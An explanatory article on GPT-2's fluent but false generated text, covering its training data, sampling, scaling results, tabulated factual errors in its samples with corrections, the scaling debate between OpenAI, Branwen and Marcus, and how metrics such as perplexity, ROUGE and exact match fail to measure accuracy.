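# GPT-2's fluent but false text, and whether scale alone makes language models accurate

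## Background: what GPT-2 was and what it was trained to do

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and writes by choosing one piece after another. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and published a few texts the model had written. The best known is a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The texts read well and stayed on topic, but they also contained false history, contradictions and invented people. Because GPT-2 was far larger than the model before it, people have since cited these samples as evidence that making a language model larger does not by itself make it accurate.

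OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word, given all the words before it, rather than to be accurate. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes this prediction objective in one line.

### Predicting the next token

Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them and can take in 1,024 at a time. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper behind the announcement, wrote the probability of a text x, made of the tokens s₁ to sₙ, as a product:

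p(x) = ∏ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n

The upright bar means "given". So the probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until text that people actually wrote gets a high probability. Nobody has to label anything. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, a documentation page by the company that hosts the model for download, the recipe is that the correct answers are the same text shifted one token to the right, while a mask hides the tokens still to come. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. Researchers usually report it in another form, perplexity, which is the number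 e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125:

- loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.125) / 3 = (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079) / 3 ≈ 1.386
- perplexity = e^1.386 ≈ 4

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction. Perplexity measures only how well the model predicts the training text, so where that text is false, the false token counts as correct.

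### Four sizes and one body of text

OpenAI trained four models, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters. These counts contained an error, so the same models also appear in the literature as 124M, 355M, 774M and 1,558M. The smallest is the same size as GPT, the 2018 predecessor. In the paper, "GPT-2" refers only to the largest model, but people now use the name for all four. OpenAI was worried about deceptive and abusive text at scale, so it released the models in stages to give people time to study each size. It released the smallest in February 2019, the second in May, the third in August and the largest in November, when it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

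All four models were trained on WebText, a dataset that OpenAI made for the purpose. Radford and colleagues wanted a large amount of varied text, but Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained a lot of unintelligible material. They therefore used links from Reddit, a discussion site, to select pages. They collected every outbound link posted up to December 2017 that had earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval by other users. This gave them 45 million links and, after they removed duplicates and cleaned up the rest, slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. Karma is a rough sign that somebody found a page interesting, educational or funny, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the facts.

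OpenAI then removed all Wikipedia pages from the training data. This was sensible for testing, because many test sets draw on Wikipedia and a model scores misleadingly well on text it has already seen. But it makes GPT-2 an awkward basis for conclusions about factual knowledge, since Wikipedia was the web's largest collection of plain statements about people, places and events. Few other well-known models were trained without it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) puts Wikipedia's share of the training data at 76% for BERT (a Google model from 2018), 3% for GPT-3, 4.5% for Meta's LLaMA and 0% for GPT-2.

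Some of Wikipedia's content surely got into WebText anyway, because other sites copy and paraphrase it. Radford and colleagues found that about 2.4% of the eight-word sequences in WikiText-103, a test set of Wikipedia articles, also occur in WebText, though some of those are just common phrases.

The evidence on how much the missing Wikipedia pages hurt GPT-2's accuracy is indirect and mixed. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia only. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, they reached 7.4% correct, while Pythia-1.4B, a somewhat larger model trained on a broad mix of sources, got 8.7%. The Wikipedia models used between 0.03% and 4.7% as many training tokens as models of similar size, so an encyclopedia seems to be a very efficient source of factual knowledge per token. But both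 scores are poor, and OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on vastly more text, reached 13.9%.

A more striking result comes from *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), whose authors trained an 8-billion-parameter model further on a trillion tokens of text generated from Wikipedia, mixed with as much ordinary pretraining data. Its score on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard questions about little-known facts, went from about 7% to 23.5%, ahead of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. This was no matter of simply adding the articles, however: the run came to 8 trillion tokens in all. In *Probing Across Time* (2021), which followed what a model called RoBERTa learned from different kinds of text, factual knowledge depended on the kind of text more than any other knowledge tested. Knowledge of language itself came faster than the rest, whatever the source. (The factual tests came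 from Wikipedia, which favours models trained on it.)

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) reports contrary evidence from T5, a Google model trained mostly on web pages. Further training on Wikipedia with the same objective had "virtually no effect" on T5's answers to factual questions, even though the correct answers came from Wikipedia articles. Its answers did improve when it was trained instead to fill in names and dates hidden from Wikipedia sentences. But T5's web text already included some Wikipedia, so its case differs somewhat from GPT-2's.

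GPT-2 probably learned fewer facts because of the pages missing from its training text, but adding them would not have made it reliable. Still, some of its errors may have come from the choice of text rather than the model's size.

### From probabilities to prose

A trained model produces only probabilities, and the method used to pick a token from them considerably affects how the text reads. OpenAI used top-k sampling with k = 40 for its samples. At each step, the program keeps the 40 most probable tokens, discards the other 50,000 or so, and scales up the 40 probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the 40 tokens together hold 0.8 of the probability, for instance, a token that had 0.2 now has 0.25. The program then draws one token at random using the new probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

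Both simpler methods work badly. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried them on the 762M model, the second-largest of the four, with OpenAI's unicorn prompt. Searching for the most probable continuation gave a sentence that repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Drawing from the full list of probabilities gave nonsense about "cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros". This happens because the full list includes tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up often enough to make the text incoherent.

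Holtzman and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the texts, using the same model. Human writing scored 12.38, text drawn from the full list 22.73, and text from top-k sampling with k = 40 only 6.88. The lower score means that top-k text is more predictable than human writing, which helps explain why it reads so smoothly.

None of this removes false statements. Cutting the tail of unlikely words removes words that do not fit, but a wrong year fits as well as the right one. Suppose the text is "Napoleon died in", and after the cut the correct year, 1821, has a probability of 0.3 while other years share the rest. The program will then write a false date seven times in ten, even if 1821 is the most likely year. A false statement in a sample therefore does not prove that the model failed to learn the right answer.

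### What greater size improved

Larger versions of GPT-2 predicted text better. One of the clearest demonstrations is LAMBADA, a test in which the model must guess the last word of a passage. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) built the test from novels in *The LAMBADA dataset*. They kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the word after reading all of it and nobody could guess it from the last sentence alone. About one passage in 25 met both conditions.

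| Parameters | Layers | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Typical probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 12 | 35.13 | 2.8% |
| 345M | 24 | 15.60 | 6.4% |
| 762M | 36 | 10.87 | 9.2% |
| 1,542M | 48 | 8.63 | 11.6% |

The last column shows the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 1 divided by the perplexity. The best earlier perplexity was 99.8, so even the smallest model improved on it greatly. With a filter to exclude words that rarely end a sentence, the largest model picked the right word 63% of the time. OpenAI put human accuracy above 95%.

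LAMBADA measures how well a model keeps track of a passage. Paperno and colleagues chose unpublished novels so that general knowledge of the world would be of little use, and in more than 80% of the passages the missing word appears earlier in the text. A model can therefore improve a great deal on this test without learning historical facts.

All four models still underfitted WebText, meaning that they had not captured all the regularities in their training data. Perplexity was similar on the training text and on text held back from training, and both fell as the models grew. Longer training was still lowering perplexity on the held-back text. OpenAI expected further gains from more computation and data. GPT-2 was thus an early model in a continuing trend, and we can't tell from its mistakes alone how that trend would continue.

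### Fluency, coherence and factual accuracy

"Better text" can mean at least three things. Fluency is grammatical, natural style, whatever the text says. Coherence means that it keeps to its subject and hangs together from one statement to the next. Factual accuracy is agreement between its claims and the world, or between its claims and a source document where there is one. Some invented sentences about a river show how they come apart:

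- Fluent and coherent but false: "The Danube rises in northern Spain and flows west to the Atlantic, which it reaches at Lisbon."
- Fluent and true but incoherent: "The Danube flows into the Black Sea, and therefore a violin has four strings."
- Coherent and true but not fluent: "Danube river it begin in Germany, after into Black Sea is go."

The first kind causes the trouble, because a reader who doesn't know the river has no basis for judging the text. Readers can spot the third kind at once.

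When Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 summarise news articles, the results looked like summaries but often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. Such a summary can describe a possible crash and still be inaccurate, because it has to match the article.

At the final release of GPT-2, OpenAI reported that researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The scores rose with model size, from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355M model to 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the largest. People could give these ratings without checking any facts, so the scores do not measure accuracy. In a passage that Hugging Face quotes, OpenAI warned that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction" and said it did not support uses that require the text to be true.

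### The claim about scale

The claim under examination is that scale alone does not make a language model factually accurate. Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation used in training. These can grow separately, so it matters which one a study increased. "Alone" means that developers change neither the training objective nor what they add after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-2 was only pretrained. Later models also go through post-training, which shapes how they answer, and many can search the web or reason at length before replying. If such a model makes fewer errors than GPT-2, scale may explain only part of the improvement.

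More than scale changed between GPT and GPT-2. OpenAI called GPT-2 a "direct scale-up" of GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data, but GPT was trained on unpublished books and GPT-2 on web pages. Comparing the four sizes of GPT-2 isolates the effect of model size better, because all four were trained on the same text with the same objective.

People who cite GPT-2's samples may be making either of two claims. The first is that a model can be much larger than its predecessor and still state falsehoods fluently, which a handful of samples is enough to show. The second is that factual errors will persist however large models become. The samples are weak evidence for this because they come from one model that was trained without Wikipedia pages, still underfitted its data, and generated text by random sampling. Testing the second claim requires measuring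 accuracy at many model sizes, separately for different sources of error, since greater size may remove some sources and leave others.

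## What GPT-2's samples got right and wrong, and what was concluded from them

OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's writing in its announcement and in the appendix to the technical paper. The announcement showed eight texts that OpenAI had picked by hand. The appendix has a fairer comparison. Radford and colleagues took five random articles that they had kept out of the training data, had both the smallest and the largest model continue each one, and printed the results without selecting among them. Each model was given 768 tokens and generated 256 more, using top-k sampling with k = 40. The two models differ only in size, so any difference between their continuations comes from size or chance.

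### Two continuations of an article on Spain

One of the five articles describes historical sights in Spain. The printed part mentions the Great Mosque of Córdoba, the Alhambra palace in Granada and two medieval synagogues, then breaks off just after a heading, "Reconquista and Imperial era". (The Reconquista is the centuries-long process in which Christian kingdoms took the Iberian Peninsula from its Muslim rulers.)

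The smallest model, with 117 million parameters, went on to write mostly about emperors:

| Claim by the smallest model | Historical record |
|---|---|
| The Spanish Empire existed in the 9th century BC | It began in the late 15th century AD |
| By 1150 it had become a small, secularized empire | Several Christian kingdoms and Muslim rulers divided Spain in 1150 |
| A ruler took the title Emperor of Naples in 1050 | Naples was a duchy, and no such title existed |
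| The Danube ran from Gibraltar into southern Spain | It runs from Germany to the Black Sea |
| The Roman army destroyed it in a day | Rome had lost Spain centuries earlier, and armies don't destroy rivers |
| A Ferdinand took power from the Papal Throne in 1148 | No Ferdinand did |
| King Alfred II of Sweden was an imperial successor | Sweden has never had a King Alfred |
| Muslims made up half of Spain's population from 1720 | Spain had expelled most descendants of its Muslims by 1614 |

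The model also put the empire's population at no more than 200 million, which is hard to call false because all of Europe had far fewer people at the time. The grammar is also shaky, and one sentence ends with the fragment "the first of which to the west".

The largest model stayed with the Reconquista:

| Claim by the largest model | Historical record |
|---|---|
| "Reconquista" literally means "The return to the country" | It means "reconquest" |
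| Castile and Aragon formed a united kingdom in 1092 and 1095 | Their rulers married in 1469 and joined the crowns in 1479 |
| People often call the reign of the Moors the "Conquest of Granada" | That is the name of the Christian war that ended it |
| The Reconquista followed the last years of Muslim rule | The Reconquista is what brought Muslim rule to an end |
| Ferdinand IX won the Battle of Poitiers in March 1189 | Spain had no Ferdinand IX, and no such battle took place in 1189 |
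| Saladin conquered Jerusalem in 1187 | Correct |
| The Moors retreated north | They retreated south |
| The Reconquista began in 1229 | Historians usually date it from the early 700s |
| It ended in 1492 | Correct |
| Granada was the last Muslim state in Spain | Correct |

By this count, the largest model got three of ten claims right, and the smallest got none of eight right. Splitting the sentences differently would change the totals a little.

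The larger model's mistakes are also closer to the truth, which makes them harder to catch. Several Ferdinands ruled Castile, and an Alfonso IX became king of León in 1188. At Poitiers, in France, the Franks defeated a Muslim army from Spain in 732 and the English defeated the French in 1356. So every part of "Ferdinand IX in the Battle of Poitiers" is related to the subject, and only the combination is false. Almost any reader will notice that the Danube is not at Gibraltar, but someone who knows little Spanish history would probably miss the mistake about Ferdinand IX.

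GPT-2 gave the right date for Saladin's capture of Jerusalem but presented it as part of the Christian reconquest of Spain. Saladin was a Muslim ruler who took the city from Christians, and Jerusalem is at the other end of the Mediterranean from Spain. A fact-checker who looked up only the name, the city and the year would miss the error. The text also contradicts itself about when the Reconquista took place. It gives the dates 1092 and 1095, then describes the Reconquista as ending and resuming, and then dates it from 1229 to 1492.

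The 1.5-billion-parameter model's text was more grammatical than the 117-million-parameter model's, no longer drifted off topic to Sweden, and took more of its content from the right part of history. The larger model still couldn't reliably connect names, places and dates correctly.

The largest model may have taken even its three correct facts from the article it was given. The paper prints only about a third of that text, and the rest may have mentioned 1492 or the fall of Granada. The model is less likely to have copied long passages from its training data. Radford and colleagues looked for eight-word sequences that GPT-2's samples shared with WebText, and found less than 1% overlap in most samples and none in over 30%, compared with a median of 2.6% for the real continuations. But a date is much shorter than eight words, so we can't tell from this where the model got 1187.

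Chance also matters with so few claims. If size made no difference to accuracy, and three of the eighteen claims would be true whichever model made them, all three would be among the largest model's ten about 15% of the time (120 of the 816 ways to choose three claims from eighteen). The uncertainty is larger still because claims in the same text depend on one another.

The other pairs of samples look similar. In a post about sneakers, the smallest model described a garment with "a pair of long legs to keep things nice". The largest wrote a believable fashion blog about "ASICS Tiger Killshots", but the Killshot is a Nike shoe. In biographies of American Civil War soldiers, the largest model made up whole careers with exact dates.

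GPT-2 models of different sizes continued an article on the video game Pac-Man that had just explained how the pink ghost chases the player. The smallest model wrote that Pac-Man jumps off a cliff and vanishes into space. The largest began an entry for the next ghost, as a real guide would. It called the ghost Buster and said that he is yellow and hides in a safe house whose doors the player reveals with the space bar. The game has no such ghost, and the arcade machine has a joystick but no space bar.

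The last article concerned Cygwin, software that provides a Unix-like environment on Windows. According to the article, a folder of security keys needs the permission code 0600, which keeps it private to its owner. The smallest model discussed "Cygwin 7 on Linux", which makes little sense for a Windows program. The largest gave neat instructions that were bad advice by the article's standard, because they set every file to 2644, a code that lets every user of the computer read it.

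### The unicorns and other chosen samples

The unicorn story continues a human-written prompt in which a scientist finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote Andean valley. OpenAI generated ten continuations and published the best. Radford and colleagues included it to show that the model could handle a prompt unlike anything in its training data, and said that samples from such prompts were generally worse than others.

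The result has the shape of a science story, with a named expert, quotations and a cautious ending about DNA tests. The expert, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, is an invention, as is everything he reports. None of that is a factual error in the ordinary sense, because the prompt asked for a story about an event that never happened. The sample's real mistakes are contradictions:

- The unicorns have a "distinctive horn" and are also "four-horned". A unicorn has one horn by definition.
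- Scientists have only just found them, yet somebody has finally solved their mystery "after almost two centuries".
- One can see them from the air, and they are close enough to touch.
- They may descend from a lost race of people who lived in the region before humans arrived.
- They may have come into being when a human met a unicorn, so there must already have been one.

The unicorn story is therefore good evidence that GPT-2 failed to keep its text coherent with what it had already written. It's poor evidence about factual accuracy, though people often use it that way.

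The announcement gave the number of tries behind each of its eight samples:

| Subject of the prompt | Tries | An error in the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Unicorns in the Andes | 10 | Unicorns with four horns |
| Theft of nuclear material | 1 | A U.S. Energy Secretary who never held the post |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | 2 | She is 19; she was 26 when OpenAI published the sample |
| GPT-2 itself | 1 | A caption for a figure that isn't there |
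| Legolas and Gimli fighting orcs | 1 | Gimli is in the thick of a battle but takes no part in it |
| Causes of the U.S. Civil War | 5 | A quotation with the wrong speaker and year |
| John F. Kennedy returning as a robot | 25 | A human brain of about 1.5 cubic centimetres, roughly a thousandth of the real size |
| A rant against recycling | 25 | Recycling contributes to obesity |

The nuclear theft story mixes the real and the invented more thoroughly than the unicorn one. Kahn (2019), in *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI*, printed it in full as an example of the fake news that such a program could produce. The theft came from the fictional prompt, but the model added its own errors about the real world. It named Tom Hicks as Energy Secretary, when Rick Perry held the office. It put Research Triangle Park, which is in North Carolina, at the University of Cincinnati.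 It gave the Energy Department an office whose name differs by one word from that of a real office at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Kahn was concerned with disinformation, where such errors matter only if they stop readers from believing the story.

The homework essay on the Civil War contains the most instructive error in the collection, because its prompt asked for facts. GPT-2 wrote that Jefferson said in 1791, "Our Constitution was made only for a moral and religious people". The quotation is almost word for word from John Adams, who wrote it in 1798. GPT-2 had evidently learned the sentence but attached it to the wrong founding father. In the same essay, it correctly wrote that Jefferson had a grandson named Thomas after him.

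A model whose texts are bad nine times out of ten can still look excellent in a collection of hand-picked samples like OpenAI's. If a share p of a model's texts is good, the chance of getting at least one good text in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, that chance is 10% for one try, 65% for ten and 93% for twenty-five. OpenAI called its selection "meta-cherry-picking" but maintained that the samples were not too unrepresentative.

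This selection bias favours GPT-2, however. Someone chose the unicorn story as the best of ten samples, yet it describes unicorns with four horns. The chosen samples are unreliable evidence of how well GPT-2 usually wrote, but they still show that even its better texts contained errors.

### Summaries of articles the model had just read

GPT-2 also made errors when it summarized news articles. Missing knowledge might explain the invented Energy Secretary, but it can't explain these errors, because the facts were in the articles. Radford and colleagues placed "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, had the model write 100 tokens, and kept the first three sentences. The program chose between only the two most probable tokens at each step, so the errors didn't come from picking unlikely words either.

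The paper prints three of these summaries. One, for an article on a replica of the Chauvet cave in France, is good. Another, for an article on private submarines, describes a vessel that "can dive to 984 feet (300 metres)" and can also reach the bottom of the ocean. The conversion is right, but the ocean is on average more than ten times that deep. The third, for an article on a Yemeni family fleeing an air raid, reports that Saudi Arabia is leading a bombing campaign. Nothing in it looks false, but it fails because it leaves out the family.

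More generally, the model tended to dwell on the last part of an article and to confuse details, such as the number of cars in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. The paper reports a similar habit in a reading test, where GPT-2 often answered a "who" question with some name from the document. In these errors, as in the Spanish history, the model chose the wrong item of the right kind.

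The paper gives no count of these mistakes. It scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. GPT-2 averaged 21.4, barely more than three random sentences from the article (21.0) and far less than its first three sentences (31.6). Without the "TL;DR:" hint, GPT-2's average fell to 15.0.

A ROUGE score doesn't measure whether a summary is true. For example, the cave article gives Caverne du Pont-d'Arc as the replica's name, but the human-written summary uses that name for the original cave. A model that repeated the mistake would have scored higher.

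### OpenAI's own account of the failures

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it listed the model's failures as repetitive text, sudden changes of topic and "world modeling failures", such as writing about fires burning under water. It generally took a few tries to get a good sample. The model produced "reasonable samples about 50% of the time" on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, but it could do badly on technical or obscure subjects.

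The 50% figure is the closest thing to an error rate in the announcement, but OpenAI didn't define "reasonable", and nothing suggests that anyone checked facts to arrive at the number. The published numbers of tries partly support the remark about familiar subjects, since the Tolkien story took one try and the Cyrus story took two. But recycling and the Civil War are also familiar subjects, and the recycling sample took 25 tries and the Civil War sample five.

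The warnings became more explicit as OpenAI released the larger versions. Its final release post, in November 2019, mentions a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and where it may fail. The card, as quoted by Hugging Face, warns against any use that requires the text to be true. The secondary uses OpenAI thought likely were help with grammar and autocompletion, poetry and fiction, and games and amusing chatbots, and false text does little harm in most of these.

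OpenAI's stated reason was that "large-scale language models like GPT-2" don't distinguish fact from fiction, which is a claim about a type of model and not only about GPT-2. OpenAI left open whether a much larger model of that type would do better. In the notes that accompany the code, it also named inaccuracies in the training data as a source of error, and advised users to evaluate the model carefully for their own purpose, especially where reliability matters.

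### The argument from the samples

The argument that people draw from all this usually goes something like this:

1. GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of GPT and more than ten times the training data.
2. It wrote far more fluently and coherently.
3. It still made many false statements.
4. Therefore a large increase in scale can improve the writing without making it accurate.
5. Therefore further increases will not make it accurate either.

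A few samples are enough to establish the fourth statement. Choosing the best outputs doesn't weaken the case for it, and the Spanish history, which nobody chose, supports it even without the unicorn sample.

The fifth statement doesn't follow. It would require evidence that the errors come from something that size cannot change, and texts from a single model can't show that. Even the five pairs give only two points on a curve. If the share of false claims really did fall from 100% to 70% between the smallest model and the largest, the texts printed in the paper don't show whether it would keep falling to nearly zero in larger models or level off at 50%.

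The paired samples are slight evidence that accuracy improved with scale. The largest model's history of Spain is more accurate than the smallest model's, and the largest model also answered several times as many trivia questions correctly. People who cite the samples to show that accuracy did not come with scale tend to confuse a model that is still inaccurate with one that is no more accurate than smaller models.

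Another difficulty is that a sampled text is only one of many the model could have produced. The paper shows six continuations of the same cake recipe, all by the largest model. In one, the cake bakes at a sensible 350 °F for 30 to 40 minutes, until a tester comes out clean. Another lists ingredients for meringue cookies that include butter, flour and an egg yolk but no egg white, which meringue requires. A reader who saw only one of these could misjudge how well GPT-2 writes recipes.

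The method of choosing tokens also affects what GPT-2 writes. The Gettysburg Address appears about 40 times in WebText. Given its first sentence and a half, GPT-2 recovered the speech when the program always chose the most probable token. When the program sampled randomly from the full list, GPT-2 typically drifted into imitation within 100 to 200 tokens. So some of what looks like ignorance in a sample may come from random sampling. Sampling can't explain all of it, since the submarine summary went wrong with only two tokens to choose from at each step.

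The argument most lacks a count of the errors in GPT-2's samples. In May 2019 OpenAI released about 250,000 texts for each of the four model sizes and each sampling setting, mainly so that others could study bias, misuse and the detection of machine-written text. Researchers could have checked a few hundred texts at each size, which would have been better evidence about scale and accuracy than any number of examples like the unicorn story.

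### What people expected larger models to do

With so little measured, observers of GPT-2 could look at the same mistakes and expect quite different things from its successors.

OpenAI regarded question answering, summarisation and similar tasks as parts of the general task of predicting text, since an article followed by its summary is also text to predict. A model that predicts text better should therefore do these tasks better, and OpenAI expected their scores to rise with "more compute and data". It didn't promise that errors would disappear, and it wasn't relying on scale alone, since it also expected gains from fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task.

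Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) went much further. Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote it after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a suitable type of network, they need only train larger and larger versions of it, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because that is the easiest way for the network to do well on so much varied data.

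He starts with what a model has to learn to predict text. Its prediction error is measured in bits per character, and lower is better. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits. A model that has learned how common each letter is needs about 5, and one that has also learned which words exist needs between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, although the model may still write that Washington was president after Jefferson.

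After that, the remaining errors hardly affect the average. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things", the error is one missing letter. By Branwen's estimate, a model that always gets such pronouns right does less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that guesses. When a character who was alive turns up dead ten sentences later, the error adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. But people predict English at about 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen thought the gap between the models and people consisted of just such errors in logic, in causes, and in who is alive or dead, so a model could close the gap only by getting these right. He added that for factual statements "truth is one and error many", so the true version should be the best prediction.

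On this view, errors like the four-horned unicorns are to be expected from a model that has learned the easier patterns in text but not yet the harder ones. Larger models should stop making such errors, starting roughly with those that most worsen their predictions of text.

A perfect predictor of human text would plausibly have to understand a great deal, but that leaves open how large a model must be before it stops placing battles in the wrong century. Errors that barely worsen a model's predictions also give training very little to correct. Branwen raised similar doubts himself. There might not be enough text in existence to supply the necessary signal, or a model might go on absorbing surface detail without learning to reason. When asked in his own imagined dialogue what future models would learn, he answered, "I don't know." The remark about truth also depends on the training text mostly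 agreeing about what is true.

He overstated the progress when he put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73, and concluded that the loss had halved. The 3.3 is a base-2 logarithm (of a perplexity of about 10), but the formula behind the 1.73 uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the loss fell by closer to a quarter, while the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold. The two models were also tested on different text.

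The best-known sceptic was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), he found GPT-2 remarkably fluent, good at keeping to a topic and to its characters, and sometimes right about common facts, such as what to call it when the moon blocks the sun. But he complained that "the system has no idea what it is talking about".

Marcus supported this with short prompts of his own. GPT-2 gave a total of five trophies when one was added to two on a table, and 24 cookies for four plates with one cookie on each. It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", but gave "Creole" when the place was Mykonos, a Greek island. When a prompt stated that Delphi is in Greece and asked which language a man from there most likely speaks, three runs gave Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark Marcus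 had built.

Marcus argued that prediction is only one component of understanding. A person reading the trophy sentence keeps track of the objects on the table, but a predictor can sound fluent just by predicting that a number comes next. GPT-2 therefore tends to choose the wrong item from the right category, which fits the Spanish history and the hats and shirts very well. Marcus concluded that, given the data and computation already used, it was time to invest in different approaches. The following month, *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) proposed a hybrid that would combine learning with explicit knowledge, reasoning and internal models of the world.

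His evidence has some of the same weaknesses as the samples. He inferred a limit from testing only one size of model. Some of his examples aren't really errors. He counted "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent English" as a miss, but many people from Hamburg speak fluent English. Random sampling can also produce varying answers about Delphi even when a model gives Greek the highest probability. And he remarked that smaller places like Mykonos presumably appear less often in the training data, which suggests that more data might fix at least that type of mistake.

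The three positions lead to different predictions about models built in the same way but larger:

| Holder | Why GPT-2 made errors | What should happen with scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Too little computation and data, and no fine-tuning | Scores on each task go up |
| Branwen | Prediction still well short of human level | Errors disappear as prediction approaches that level |
| Marcus | Prediction alone doesn't track objects and events | Errors of the same kind remain |

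GPT-3 was the first big test, but it didn't settle the dispute. In August 2020, Marcus and Davis made the same objection to the new model in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. Two years later, Branwen judged in a follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that the hypothesis was holding up.

The blogger Scott Alexander took a similar view in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022). He described a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds simple tasks that it fails, a larger model does those tasks easily, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Alexander wrote that later versions had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Marcus agreed that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem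 had gone away.

That concession is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of GPT-2's samples, that a larger model of the same type would be just as unreliable. But it is weak evidence of how large the improvement is, because Marcus's examples were public before the later models appeared, and their training data may have included them. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia, which it had excluded from GPT-2's training data, so a corrected answer about Mykonos might be due as much to the choice of text as to the number of parameters. A fair test would put many new questions to models of several sizes trained on the same data.

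## How factual accuracy in generated text is measured

To find out whether larger models are more accurate, researchers need a way to count false statements. Most of the scores OpenAI reported for GPT-2 in 2019 did not measure how often the model's statements were false.

### Perplexity and ROUGE

Researchers calculate perplexity on text that people wrote, so it gives no direct information about the text a model generates. It also averages over all tokens, so a single fact has little effect on it. Suppose models A and B predict a 100-token paragraph equally well except for one token, a year, to which A gives a probability of 0.5 and B gives 0.05. B's average loss per token is then higher by ln(10)/100, or about 0.023. If A has a perplexity of 10, B has a perplexity of about 10.2, even though B is only one-tenth as likely to write the correct year.

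ROUGE, the measure OpenAI used for summaries, does apply to the model's own writing, but it compares words rather than claims. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with a human-written reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. These scores from Radford and colleagues lie behind GPT-2's narrow lead over random sentences:

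| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, with the "TL;DR:" hint | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |

The random sentences were copies, so they could hardly misstate the article. GPT-2's summaries did misstate it, yet they scored 0.42 points higher.

A small invented example shows why. Let the reference be "Police arrested two men in Leeds on Friday after a bank robbery", and compare two summaries:

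| Summary | Accurate? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrested two men in Paris on Friday after a bank robbery | No | 91.7 | 81.8 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| Officers in Leeds detained a pair of suspected bank robbers on Friday | Yes | 50.0 | 18.2 | 33.3 | 33.8 |

Changing the city removes one of twelve word matches and two of eleven word-pair matches. The accurate summary scores far lower because it uses different words. GPT-2's confusion of a hat with a shirt would also have lowered its score very little.

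### Exact match for short answers

OpenAI used exact match to score questions with short answers. The usual scoring program puts the answer in lower case, removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and awards a point only if the rest is identical to a reference answer. GPT-2 scored 4.1% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The 117-million-parameter model scored no higher than 1.0%, which a simple program can reach by always giving the most common answer to each type of question, such as "who" or "where".

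Exact match does measure accuracy, but only as well as the reference answers allow. Radford and colleagues printed the 30 answers in which GPT-2 had the most confidence, and exact match rejected eight of them. One was "A", for the most common blood type in Sweden. That answer is right: roughly 45% of Swedes have group A, and just under 40% have group O. The paper doesn't print the reference answer, which may have been wrong or may have been something like "A positive". (The usual program would also delete the letter A from the answer, taking it for an article.)

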